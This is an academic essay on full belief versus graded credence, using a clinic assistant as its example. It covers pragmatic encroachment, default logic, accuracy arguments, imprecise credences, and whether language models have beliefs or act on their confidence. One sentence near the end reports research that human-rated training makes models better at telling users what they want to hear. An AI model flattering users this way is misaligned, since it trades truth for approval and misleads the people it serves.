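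Staffel concludes that people must use a method that takes less effort, and that this makes their credences somewhat incoherent. Suppose someone has credences of 0.96 in A, 0.87 in B and 0.86 in "A and B", and rounds only the first up to 1. "A and B" should then be as probable as B, but the person's credences in them are still 0.86 and 0.87.

She also concludes that if the purpose of beliefs is to save effort, a norm that takes more effort to follow than the beliefs save can't be the right norm for them, not even as an ideal. Similarly, if a university bought bicycles so that students could cross the campus faster, then forbade anyone to ride above walking pace, nobody would have a reason to use them. This gives another reason to doubt that full consistency is the standard for a limited reasoner's beliefs. This reason wouldn't apply to a reasoner powerful enough to check consistency with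 little effort, but that reasoner would also have less need of beliefs.

Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, tries to rescue pseudo-conditionalization with a computationally tractable version. It relies on full beliefs about which claims influence which others, rather than full beliefs about the individual claims. For instance, the clinic's assistant might fully believe that a flooded road has no bearing on whether two drugs interact, while still assigning credences to whether the road is flooded and whether the drugs interact.

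### Settling a question

A second argument for full belief is that it frees attention. Richard Holton, in 2014, modelled belief on intention. Someone who has decided to take the train stops comparing it with the bus and can plan the day around the timetable. Similarly, someone who believes that the clinic opens at eight treats the question as settled. A credence of 0.95 leaves it open, and a reasoner with limited time can't plan if every question stays open.

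The clinic's assistant might book a blood test for 8:15, tell the laboratory when to expect the sample, and send the patient a reminder. All three tasks depend on the opening time. If the assistant reconsidered every way the opening time might be wrong at each step, the work would grow quickly and the plan would probably stay the same. Staffel cites work by Dallmann showing that thinkers with limited resources do better to ignore further evidence once it is unlikely to change their opinion much.

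Holton held that people can't form credences at all. Moss (2019) finds this too drastic in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*. People often round the time to the nearest hour because it is easier to think that way, but that doesn't mean they can't think in minutes.

The more serious objection is that a reasoner can close a question without believing anything. Michael Bratman pointed out in 1992 that people often take things for granted in a particular context for practical reasons, which he called *acceptance*. Someone budgeting for building work might take the highest estimate for granted so that the money doesn't run out, while believing that the real cost will be lower. Staffel explains the usual distinction: a person can decide to accept a claim however improbable they think it is, whereas belief mostly comes from automatic processes they don't control. If the clinic's developers instruct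 the assistant to assume that any patient might be allergic to penicillin, they are asking it to accept something for safety's sake, which would make sense even for a patient who almost certainly has no allergy. Planning therefore requires some way of taking claims for granted, but this need not be belief.

### A default that high stakes can override

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, explain what belief is in terms of the need for shortcuts. Their example is Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop near the store, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the express.

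Renzo has ignored the possibility that the scanner will reject his ticket and he'll have to buy another. If he gave this a probability of 0.0001, the expected costs would be $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he would still choose the same train. He has ignored countless other possibilities too, and the store would close before he could consider them all. So he has to treat some uncertain claims as true. He can't always stop to work out whether he should, because that reasoning would also need shortcuts, and so on without end. At least some of the time, he must treat claims as true automatically.

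The habit would be dangerous, though, if nothing could interrupt it. Ross and Schroeder therefore expect people to have a *default* disposition to treat certain claims as true, and to stop doing so when the harm a mistake could do is salient. They propose that believing a claim involves having this disposition.

In the clinic, the assistant may believe both that the doors open at eight and that the two drugs are safe together. When a patient asks when to come in, it treats the opening time as true and answers "eight" without considering the 0.05 chance that it is wrong. When a patient asks whether to take both drugs tonight, the possible harm is salient and overrides the default, so the assistant falls back on its credence of 0.95, works out as before that answering isn't worth the risk, and refers the patient to staff. It can still believe that the drugs are safe, and could rely on that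 belief in a rough estimate of how many patients will need a medication review this month.

An assistant that treats claims as true by default may fail to reconsider them when it should, because the risk of error isn't salient. Suppose the patient asks what to have for breakfast before taking the morning tablets. The assistant might treat this as only a question about food and not reconsider whether the tablets are safe together. It can't solve this by calculating expected utilities for every claim it relies on, since the default is meant to avoid that calculation. Staffel points out that this difficulty is close to the *frame problem* in AI, roughly the problem of how a system can tell what is relevant without checking everything. Risks too small to be salient individually may also add up over a long chain of reasoning.

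The override also requires a credence. Wimmer (2021) denies that belief entails a disposition of this kind, but explains that on Ross and Schroeder's view, a person relies on their credence instead of their belief when the stakes are high. An assistant that had discarded its 0.95 credence when it formed the belief would have to reconstruct it.

*Reasoning simplifying attitudes* discusses an argument by Alexander Dinges (2021) that people with a high credence in a claim are also disposed to treat it as true, so credences simplify reasoning as much as beliefs do. Ross and Schroeder describe a man, Quirin, who treats a claim as true when his credence is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but as extremely probable when his credence is higher. His case shows that high credence and treating a claim as true are different things, because it is possible to have the first without the second. But Quirin is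 invented and unusual, and Dinges could reply that ordinary people aren't like him. Mary's lottery ticket is better evidence, because many ordinary people are very confident that their ticket will lose and still don't plan as if it were certain to.

If Ross and Schroeder are right, beliefs and credences also go wrong in different ways. Someone who believes a falsehood is wrong about the matter, whereas someone with a credence of 0.99 in it can reply that they took no stand and allowed for the other possibility. This defence addresses only whether they were wrong, not how inaccurate they were, and a scoring rule would still penalise the 0.99 heavily.

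### Do stakes change what one may believe?

In another of Ross and Schroeder's cases, Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right in the fridge is almond butter. A friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah hands over that sandwich. It seems natural to say that she knows it is almond butter. Suppose instead that the guest is her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, and that one of the other sandwiches is peanut butter and looks the same. Sarah gives him tuna. Many people then want to say she doesn't know that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, although her evidence is the same.

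*Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that practical matters, such as how much harm would result from acting on a claim if it were false, can affect whether a person knows the claim or is permitted to believe it. One explanation is that believing a claim is having a credence in it high enough to act on, so the threshold for belief rises with the stakes. Ross and Schroeder find versions of this explanation in work by Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. In the clinic, the assistant's credence of 0.95 is high enough to act on for the opening time but not for the drugs, so on this account it would believe only the claim about the opening time.

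The main objection is that a change in interests is not evidence. Suppose the clinic begins to monitor its patients so closely that staff would catch any bad reaction early. The loss from a wrong answer about the drugs then falls from 200 to 5, the same as for the opening time. On this view, the assistant would come to believe that the drugs are safe together without having learned anything about them. Ross and Schroeder give the example of Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and loses her life if she is wrong. She should refuse, but it would be strange to say that the offer has stopped her from believing that steel is stronger.

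The view also has trouble with low stakes. Consider the claim that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Almost nothing anyone does depends on this, so any credence is high enough to act on. The simplest version of the view then implies that people believe both the claim and its negation. Weatherson's version avoided this by requiring a credence above one half, but Ross and Schroeder think this is still far too low for a claim on which nothing depends. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) has since called it a mistake to identify beliefs with something computed from the outputs of deliberation, and now looks to the inputs.

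Ross and Schroeder can still allow that stakes affect knowledge. On their account, Sarah may keep her belief about the sandwich while her nephew visits, but she has no justification for actively relying on it then. They think knowledge requires such justification. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief, but they combine this with permissivism. If the evidence permits either believing or suspending judgment, the stakes could decide between the two without counting as evidence.

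Moss suspects that much of this dispute comes from the way people talk. People say "it's three o'clock" at two minutes to three, which is accurate enough unless someone is setting a watch. Moss argues that "Smith believes that Jones smokes" works the same way. Strictly, it would mean that Smith is certain, but people use it to say he is close enough to certain for the purposes at hand.

In her example, Smith and Brown both believe that Jones earns exactly $149,682 a year. Smith is helping some Girl Scouts decide whether Jones could afford a few boxes of cookies, and one can truly say that he believes she makes $150,000. Brown is doing Jones's taxes, and one can't truly say that he believes this. So in one sense, whether someone believes that Jones makes $150,000 depends on their interests. But Smith and Brown agree on everything about her salary, and each would act as the other does if they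 swapped tasks. Likewise, the assistant's 0.95 is close enough to certainty for opening hours but not for drug interactions. If the clinic's monitoring improves, people may start to say that the assistant believes the drugs are safe, even though its opinion of the drugs hasn't changed.

Moss treats the preface paradox in a similar way. A woman in a cinema thinks that there are three hundred people there, sees one more person come in, and still thinks that there are three hundred. Her thoughts are all true when read loosely, though they contradict each other when read exactly. An author can likewise be nearly certain of each sentence in a book and nearly certain that one of them is false, without contradiction.

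Moss allows that a robot whose thoughts contained only exact figures could still count as believing that Jones makes $150,000. Her account therefore gives the clinic no reason to build a separate store of beliefs into its assistant. But it doesn't settle whether the assistant should plan for the chance that it is wrong, which the designers have to decide. Two assistants could both have a credence of 0.95 that the clinic opens at eight, and one might account for the remaining 0.05 throughout its planning while the other ignored it from the start. People might say that both believe the clinic opens at eight, although only the second has simplified its planning.

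### Default logic and probabilistic networks

AI researchers faced this choice decades before language models. Ordinary logic is a poor model of everyday reasoning because a new premise never removes a conclusion. Raymond Reiter's *default logic*, published in 1980, adds rules that hold only in the absence of contrary information. Under such a rule, an assistant might conclude that a clinic opens at eight tomorrow if tomorrow is a weekday and nothing the assistant believes rules this out. The conclusion has no degree of confidence attached, and the assistant can use it as a premise like any other. If the assistant later learns that tomorrow is a public holiday, it retracts the conclusion and everything derived from it.

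Defaults can conflict. Suppose another default is that the clinic opens at ten on staff training days, and tomorrow is both a weekday and a training day. Applying either rule blocks the other. Default logic then gives two acceptable sets of conclusions, which Reiter called *extensions*, and no way to choose between them unless someone ranks the rules. Now suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and the assistant assumes by default that each ticket loses. This gives 100 extensions, each with a different winner. Every extension is consistent, so the lottery paradox doesn't arise within any of them. But if the assistant picks one extension, it believes for no reason that a particular ticket will win. If it believes only what all the extensions share, it suspends judgment on every ticket. Applying a default also requires checking that its conclusion is consistent with what the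 assistant already believes, and this check can be as hard as the calculations that full belief was meant to avoid.

Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) made the case for Bayesian networks. In a network, no belief has to be retracted when news of a public holiday arrives, because the news just lowers the probability that the clinic will open at eight from 0.95 to near zero. Networks also handle a kind of inference that simple rules get wrong. Suppose a free flu vaccination day usually brings a queue to the clinic's door, and a queue is usually a sign that the clinic is opening late. An assistant that chains these two rules will conclude from the vaccination day that the clinic is opening late. In a network, the vaccination day explains the queue, so news of it lowers the probability of a late opening.

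Someone still has to decide which claims go into the network. If the designers leave out floods, the assistant will calculate every opening time as though the road were clear. It then treats "the road is clear" as true without representing that claim anywhere, so a report of a flood can't change the calculation.

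## What is lost by discarding credences?

Suppose the designers of the clinic's assistant want to save memory. Whenever the assistant's credence in a claim passes 0.9, it adds the claim to a list of beliefs and erases the number. This makes no difference for most questions, but it matters when the assistant has to combine several beliefs.

### Ten premises at 0.95

The assistant plans a patient's morning, and the plan works only if ten claims are all true, such as that the doors open at eight and that the courier comes at nine. Each claim had a credence of 0.95, above the threshold for belief, before the assistant erased the credences. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. If each credence had been 0.999, that chance would have been about 1%, but the list of beliefs would have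 been the same.

Dependence between the premises can raise the figure of 0.60 or lower it.

| How the ten premises are related | Credence that all ten are true | Credence that at least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| All come from one leaflet, which is entirely right or entirely wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Independent | 0.60 | almost 1 |
| "Ticket 1 will lose" to "ticket 10 will lose", in a lottery with 20 tickets and one winner | 0.50 | 1 |

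If ten premises each have a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is at least 0.50, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, which is 10 × 0.05. Premises that share a source tend to be true or false together, which helps a plan that needs all of them but hurts a plan that needs only one. Suppose the assistant has ten ways to warn a patient, and each works 95% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one is almost certain to work. If they all depend on the same phone network, the chance that at least one works may be only 0.95.

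A defender of beliefs could limit the number of premises in an argument. If the assistant has recorded only that each premise passed 0.9, three of them together must have a credence of at least 0.7, but ten together could have a credence close to 0. A limit of three premises would therefore prevent the worst mistakes, but it would also forbid an argument from ten premises at 0.9999, which together must have a credence of at least 0.999. The defender can add that the conclusion's credence may be higher than 0.60, since the patient's morning might go well even if one of the premises is false.

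### When is another check worth its price?

Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, begins by asking whether there was ever life on Mars. Someone who is unsure can't answer yes or no about either life or intelligent life, so they can't use those answers to express that intelligent life is far less probable. If they instead have a credence of 0.1 in life and 0.001 in intelligent life, they would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays $10 if there was life on Mars, but only one cent for one that pays the same if there was intelligent life.

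Claims that a reasoner believes can differ just as much. Suppose the assistant believes that the drugs in pair A are safe together, with credence 0.95, and that those in pair B are too, with credence 0.9999. As before, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer about drugs −200 and a referral to staff 0. Answering has an expected utility of −9.05 for pair A and 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 200 = 0.98 for pair B. The assistant should refer the patient to staff about pair A and answer about pair B, although it believes both claims.

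Suppose the assistant can first consult a database that is never wrong. If the database confirms the claim, the assistant answers and gains 1. Otherwise it refers the patient and gains 0. If the lookup carries no penalty, an assistant with credence *p* expects to gain *p*. The largest penalty it should accept for a lookup is the difference between *p* and what it would expect to gain without one.

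| Claim | Credence | Loss if wrong | Best expected utility without a lookup | Most a lookup is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening time | 0.95 | 5 | 0.70 (answer) | 0.25 |
| Drug pair A | 0.95 | 200 | 0 (refer) | 0.95 |
| Drug pair B | 0.9999 | 200 | 0.98 (answer) | 0.02 |

If a lookup costs 0.3, the assistant should pay for it only in the case of pair A.

Real databases make mistakes. Suppose one clears 99% of safe pairs but also 10% of unsafe ones. If it cleared pair A, the assistant's credence that the pair is safe would rise from 0.95 to 0.9947. The assistant should answer only if its credence is above 200/201, or about 0.9950, so it would refer the patient whatever the result, and the lookup would be worth nothing. If the database cleared only 1% of unsafe pairs, the lookup would be worth 0.84.

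A reasoner with only beliefs can't work any of this out. While it treats the claim as true, it sees no value in checking, because it assumes it already knows the result. If it reopens the question, it knows only that its credence was once above 0.9, so the value of a perfect lookup could be anything from 0 to 0.995.

The assistant could instead put the probabilities into its beliefs. It might fully believe that 5% of pairs like A turn out to be unsafe, and use that figure in the formula. This would work, but the assistant would then be using the 5% just as it would use a credence. It would also need to judge which pairs are "like A", and as Jeffrey points out, it can't get that judgment from statistics.

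### The accuracy argument

The traditional argument that a reasoner's credences should obey the probability rules is that breaking the rules can lead the reasoner to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if it is false. They would spend $1.20 and be certain to get back only $1. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that this shows only that such credences are imprudent, and he wanted an argument based on how well credences represent the world.

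Joyce starts from the idea that a full belief is simply right or wrong, so a "miss is as good as a mile", whereas "closeness counts" for credences, and a reasoner should aim to have credences as close to the truth as possible. By that standard too, 0.6 and 0.6 are a bad pair. Whichever claim is true, their total Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, which is worse than the 0.50 for credences of 0.5 and 0.5.

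The reason is geometric. On a graph with the credence in the claim on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other, the truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the probability rules lie on the straight line between those points. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either endpoint is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the endpoint, which is 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the squared distance from the truth by 0.02, whether the claim is true or false.

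According to a theorem that began with de Finetti and Savage, any credences that break the probability rules have an alternative that is more accurate in every possible state of the world, as long as the score used to measure accuracy is strictly proper and continuous (a tiny change in a credence never makes it jump). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem adds that if credences obey the rules, no alternative credences in the same claims are at least as accurate in every possible state and more accurate in some. Without this second part, every set of credences might have a better alternative, so having one might not be a flaw. The conclusion that rational credences must be probabilities also requires a premise about rationality, namely that nobody should keep an option if another is certain to be better and has no better alternative itself.

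Joyce's original argument used a longer list of axioms about accuracy than later versions do. Maher argued in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of them are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Later versions rely on strict propriety, but Pérez Carballo notes in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory* that propriety is no more self-evident than the probability rules. Joyce defended propriety in 2009 by claiming that, for any coherent credences, some body of evidence makes them the only rational response. This defence is unavailable to anyone who wants to derive what is rational from accuracy alone. In 2016 Pettigrew tried to avoid such an assumption by building on Ramsey's idea about calibration, though Pérez Carballo suspects that Pettigrew's premises are more controversial than Pettigrew thinks.

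Even if the theorem's premises hold, it may not determine how a reasoner should repair its credences. In a case from Easwaran and Fitelson, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. The natural repair is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3. But if the coin lands tails, the repaired pair has a Brier score of 0.98, which is worse than the incoherent pair's 0.65. Every pair that is certain to score better than the incoherent one has a credence in heads other than 0.7, which goes against the evidence.

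Total penalties should also be compared only between reasoners with opinions about the same claims. A reasoner with credence 0.5 in a claim and no opinion about its negation has a total penalty of 0.25, which is better than the 0.50 for having credence 0.5 in both. If a grader marked an assistant by its total penalty, the assistant could lower that penalty by having fewer opinions.

### Is accuracy a kind of utility?

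The accuracy argument uses the methods of decision theory, and some critics doubt that this is legitimate. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr considers credences that affect the facts. Suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will manage it. This gives you no more reason to expect success than failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if your aim is accuracy, you should be certain one way or the other. A credence of 1 guarantees success and a credence of 0 guarantees failure, so either would be perfectly accurate, whereas 0.5 would be inaccurate whether you succeed or fail.

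In another of Carr's cases, you will succeed if and only if your confidence in success is no higher than 0.5. The most accurate credences you can have are then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which break the probability rules. The theorem remains true because it compares credences with the facts held fixed, whereas ordinary decision theory takes into account how adopting the credences would change the facts. Carr concludes that anyone who tells reasoners to aim at accuracy must sometimes recommend incoherent credences. She would keep the requirement of coherence and look for a different explanation of why it matters.

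People's confidence rarely controls their handstands so exactly, but forecasts often change what people do. If the assistant tells patients it is 90% sure Monday will be crowded, many may come on Tuesday instead. The two ways of comparing credences agree when the assistant's credence doesn't influence the facts, as with opening hours and drug interactions.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, question whether accuracy can be measured numerically at all. In decision theory, the numbers come from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, the outcomes can be assigned numerical utilities such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between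 them. Defenders of the accuracy argument can't use this proof if they say, as they usually do, that accuracy has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

They also can't assume that any two sets of credences are comparable. In an example from the same paper, Alison has credence 0.4 in a true claim about mechanics and 0.6 in a true claim about genetics, while Bill has the reverse. Carole, with 0.4 and 0.61, is more accurate than Alison, so if Alison and Bill were equally accurate, Carole would also be more accurate than Bill. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler doubt this, because Bill is still closer to the truth about mechanics. Ranking Bill and Carole requires weighing mechanics against genetics, and even giving them equal weight is a judgment about importance.

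Moving from credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation to 0.5 in each always brings one credence closer to the truth and takes the other further from it. If the claim counts double and turns out true, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.75, which is worse than the 0.68 for 0.6 and 0.6. But about 0.53 and 0.47 beats 0.6 and 0.6 whether the claim is true or false, and under any fixed positive weights some coherent pair does the same. The objection therefore threatens the argument only if no weights are right, and a designer can choose some. The designer then can't claim that the measure is purely epistemic, but that may not matter for a clinic's assistant. The old argument about money may also be enough there, because a clinic has good reason to avoid certain losses.

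### Learning without certainty

The accuracy argument concerns reasoners that already have credences, and leaves open whether they should have full beliefs as well. Jeffrey's position, *radical probabilism*, holds that no claim about the world is ever certain and that judgments of probability don't rest on anything firmer. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had maintained in 1946 that if anything is probable, something must be certain. The standard rule for learning, *conditionalization*, seems to support Lewis. Under this rule a reasoner becomes certain of some evidence E, and its new credence in any claim A is its old credence in A given E. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey denied that justified changes of opinion must always start from a new certainty. He proposed a more general rule:

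new credence in A = (old credence in A given E) × (new credence in E) + (old credence in A given not-E) × (new credence in not-E)

Suppose the assistant has credence 0.02 that tomorrow is a public holiday. Its credence that a clinic will open at eight o'clock is 0.97 if tomorrow isn't a holiday and 0.01 if it is, which gives 0.95 overall. A blurred photograph of a notice on the clinic's door then raises its credence in a holiday to 0.7. Its new credence that the clinic will open at eight is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.97 × 0.3, or about 0.30. The assistant can make this update without being certain what the notice says. The calculation works only if the photograph is evidence about the opening time solely because it is evidence about the holiday. If it also shows water running out under the door, the 0.97 should change too.

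An assistant that replaced its beliefs with credences of 1 could also never correct its mistakes by learning from evidence. If a reasoner has credence 1 in a claim, conditionalizing on any evidence it thought possible leaves that credence at 1.

### How exact should a credence be?

The evidence may not support the assistant's credence being 0.97 rather than 0.96. Joyce himself calls exact credences a "useful fiction", and Jeffrey grants that one need not have an exact probability for life on Mars. The probability rules still apply without exact numbers. For example, life on Mars can't be less probable than intelligent life there.

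Many philosophers therefore use imprecise credences, which represent a reasoner's opinion by a set of credence functions, each assigning exact numbers to the claims. If someone is "50% to 70% sure" of having turned off the gas, their set covers that range. Imprecise credences can also distinguish ignorance from knowledge of even odds. Jeffrey thinks that someone with no idea how a thumbtack tends to land may reasonably have credence 0.5 that it will land point up, the same as for heads on an ordinary coin. With imprecise credences, that person could have 0.5 for the coin and, say, 0.2 to 0.8 for the tack.

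A defender of exact credences can reply that someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 for both a coin landing heads and a tack landing point up will respond differently to new evidence about each. In Jeffrey's example, if similar tacks land point up in 6 of 20 tosses, the credence for the next toss might reasonably fall to 0.3. The same run with an ordinary coin would hardly change the person's credence in heads. Their credences about the tack's tendencies reflect how little they know about it, even though the single number 0.5 doesn't.

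Imprecision also makes some decisions harder. If the assistant's credence in the opening time runs from 0.90 to 0.98, answering is the better choice at every value in the range. If its credence about a pair of drugs runs from 0.99 to 0.999, the expected utility of answering runs from −1.01 to 0.80, and the assistant needs a further rule. One cautious rule is to choose the act with the highest worst-case expected utility, which here means referring the patient. Someone who couldn't defend a credence of 0.97 over 0.96 may also find it no easier to defend a range that ends at 0.98 rather than 0.985.

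### Keeping credences in reserve

A reasoner can store credences, exact or imprecise, without using them at every step. On a mixed view, the assistant treats most claims as true in routine work but keeps a credence for each and consults that credence when the stakes rise. This fits Ross and Schroeder's account of belief as a default that high stakes can override.

The assistant has to update its stored credences as evidence comes in. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published rules for revising full beliefs directly. One of them, *Preservation*, requires a reasoner that learns something compatible with its beliefs to keep them all. Suppose patients complain that they found the clinic locked in the morning but don't give a time. Each complaint is compatible with an eight o'clock opening, but is twice as likely if the clinic opens at some other time. If the complaints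 are independent, five of them reduce a credence of 0.95 in the eight o'clock opening to about 0.37, but under Preservation the assistant would still believe that the clinic opens at eight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative, studied by Ted Shear and Fitelson in 2019, in which the reasoner updates its credences and then reapplies the threshold. This method satisfies all the revision rules except Preservation. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would drop its belief at the second complaint, when its credence falls to 0.83. To save effort, it could file the complaints and recalculate only when it revisits the credence.

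The assistant can't decide when to return to its credence by checking whether the expected loss from relying on the belief is too high. If *p* is its credence in the claim and *L* is the loss if the claim is false, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. To calculate this, the assistant would have to look up *p*, so it would already have returned to its credence.

It could avoid this by doing the calculation once, when it forms the belief, and storing a limit on *L*. If the designers accept an expected loss of 0.3 each time the assistant relies on a belief, the limit is 0.3/0.05 = 6 for a claim at 0.95 and 0.3/0.0001 = 3,000 for a claim at 0.9999. The assistant can then take for granted the opening time, where the loss is 5, and the safety of pair B, but it has to go back to its credence for pair A. For a plan with several premises, it can add up their chances of being false. For ten premises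 at 0.95, the sum is 0.5, which lowers the limit to 0.6. This limit holds however the premises depend on one another.

These limits are credences in another form. The assistant must also still estimate *L*, which is hard when the danger isn't obvious, as with the question about breakfast before the morning tablets. Since the assistant can't check every such estimate, the trigger must eventually be a habit or a fixed rule. For example, the designers could make the assistant return to its credences whenever a message mentions tablets. The assistant can apply that rule without using a credence, but the designers need to know how often it fails. If it misses one in ten questions about pair A, the average loss across those questions is 0.1 × 9.05, or about 0.9, which is nearly as much as the assistant expects to gain from answering a question about pair B.

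## Do language models have beliefs or credences?

An assistant can keep credences in reserve only if it has them, and if the clinic's assistant is a language model, it isn't obvious that it does. Engineers can get a number between 0 and 1 from a language model in several ways. The number may be useful, but it might not be a degree of confidence in anything.

Does a language model have internal states that work as beliefs or credences? If so, do the usual methods of measuring confidence detect them? And do norms of rationality apply to those states, so that a model whose states conflict is at fault in the way a person would be? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a model could have credences that every current method measures incorrectly.

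### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute a confidence of 75% to a model generally mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, current experimental methods may not track them, in which case the attributions would generally be false.

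They argue for the literal reading first on the grounds that researchers back up these attributions with experiments, as people do for claims of fact. They then reject two other readings. One is that researchers are only describing the probabilities the model gives to the next token, but researchers attribute confidence in claims such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which isn't about tokens. The other is that researchers only mean that one can extract a well-calibrated number from the model. But many researchers say they want *honest* models, and they recognise that a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person, without reporting any confidence of its own.

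This argument shows that researchers mean their claims literally, but the claims could still be false. The doubt about measurement also has some force, because different methods often give different results for the same model. Suppose a model is asked 100 times who directed a film and answers "Fincher" 40 times. It states a confidence of 90% in that answer, and when asked whether the answer is true, it gives "True" a probability of 0.75. At most one of these numbers can be its credence that Fincher directed the film.

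### What would make an internal state a belief

One can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering them a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. One can also pay people according to their Brier scores. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method works on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, and can restart it with no memory of the last question. So they propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses that mark to work out what to write.

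"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the four conditions for calling a model's internal representation belief-like. Roughly, the representation should be right about most things the model can be expected to know, avoid marking both a claim and its negation as true, work the same way across different subjects, and affect the model's output. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. A probe that separates true from false sentences about cities has so far passed only a test of accuracy. It may be detecting something that only correlates with truth in those sentences, such as familiar wording.

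Some sceptics say a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they ended up tracking the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helped them reproduce.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise an objection that this reply doesn't meet. They are willing to grant that models represent the world, but deny that every representation is a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Belief differs from other representations because its standard of correctness is truth. A model trained only to predict text has internal states whose function is to help with prediction.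 If a simplified, false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would serve that function well, so on this argument it isn't a belief.

Further training can change this. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce highly rated ones. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for the model's states, and those states can become beliefs. Selecting the original training text for truth, or connecting the model to the world by something other than text, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. They call things the norms don't apply to, such as toasters, *arational* rather than irrational. On their view, a model that assigns a high probability both to "Paris is in France" and to its negation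 would be irrational if it had been tuned for truthfulness, but may be arational if it has only learned to predict text.

The argument depends on what the raters reward. Herrmann and Levinstein say the same kind of training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If they are right, the standard of correctness it creates is partly about pleasing people. The argument also needs an explanation of why training sets the standard for a model's states when natural selection doesn't set it for human beliefs, which are mistaken when false even if they help someone have more children. But if a clinic's assistant gives probabilities for a claim and its negation that add up to more than 1, at least one of them will mislead patients, and the designers should fix the problem whether or not the assistant has broken a norm.

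### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Use is the condition that matters most to the clinic, because confidence can't protect a patient if it doesn't affect the assistant's behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models abstain. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. None of the models was told to reason step by step.

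In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer, which they rescaled using another 1,000 questions to improve calibration. They also asked each model separately to state its confidence. Nobody had mentioned abstaining yet, so these measurements couldn't simply reflect a choice to abstain.

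The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong ones from 363 to 134. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times as bad (*W*) as a right one is good (*R*).

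GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase was the best predictor of when it would abstain. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, or the question's topic and wording. Confidence still predicted abstention only roughly, with no sharp cut-off. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer, and it gradually became more likely to answer as its confidence rose above that.

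This correlation could exist even if confidence had no effect on whether Gemma abstained, so in the third phase the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations. They picked 25 questions on which Gemma had been much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and 25 on which the margin had been small. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, and shifted the activations one way or the other along it while Gemma was given 500 other questions. Without a shift, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, the share of its answers that were right fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

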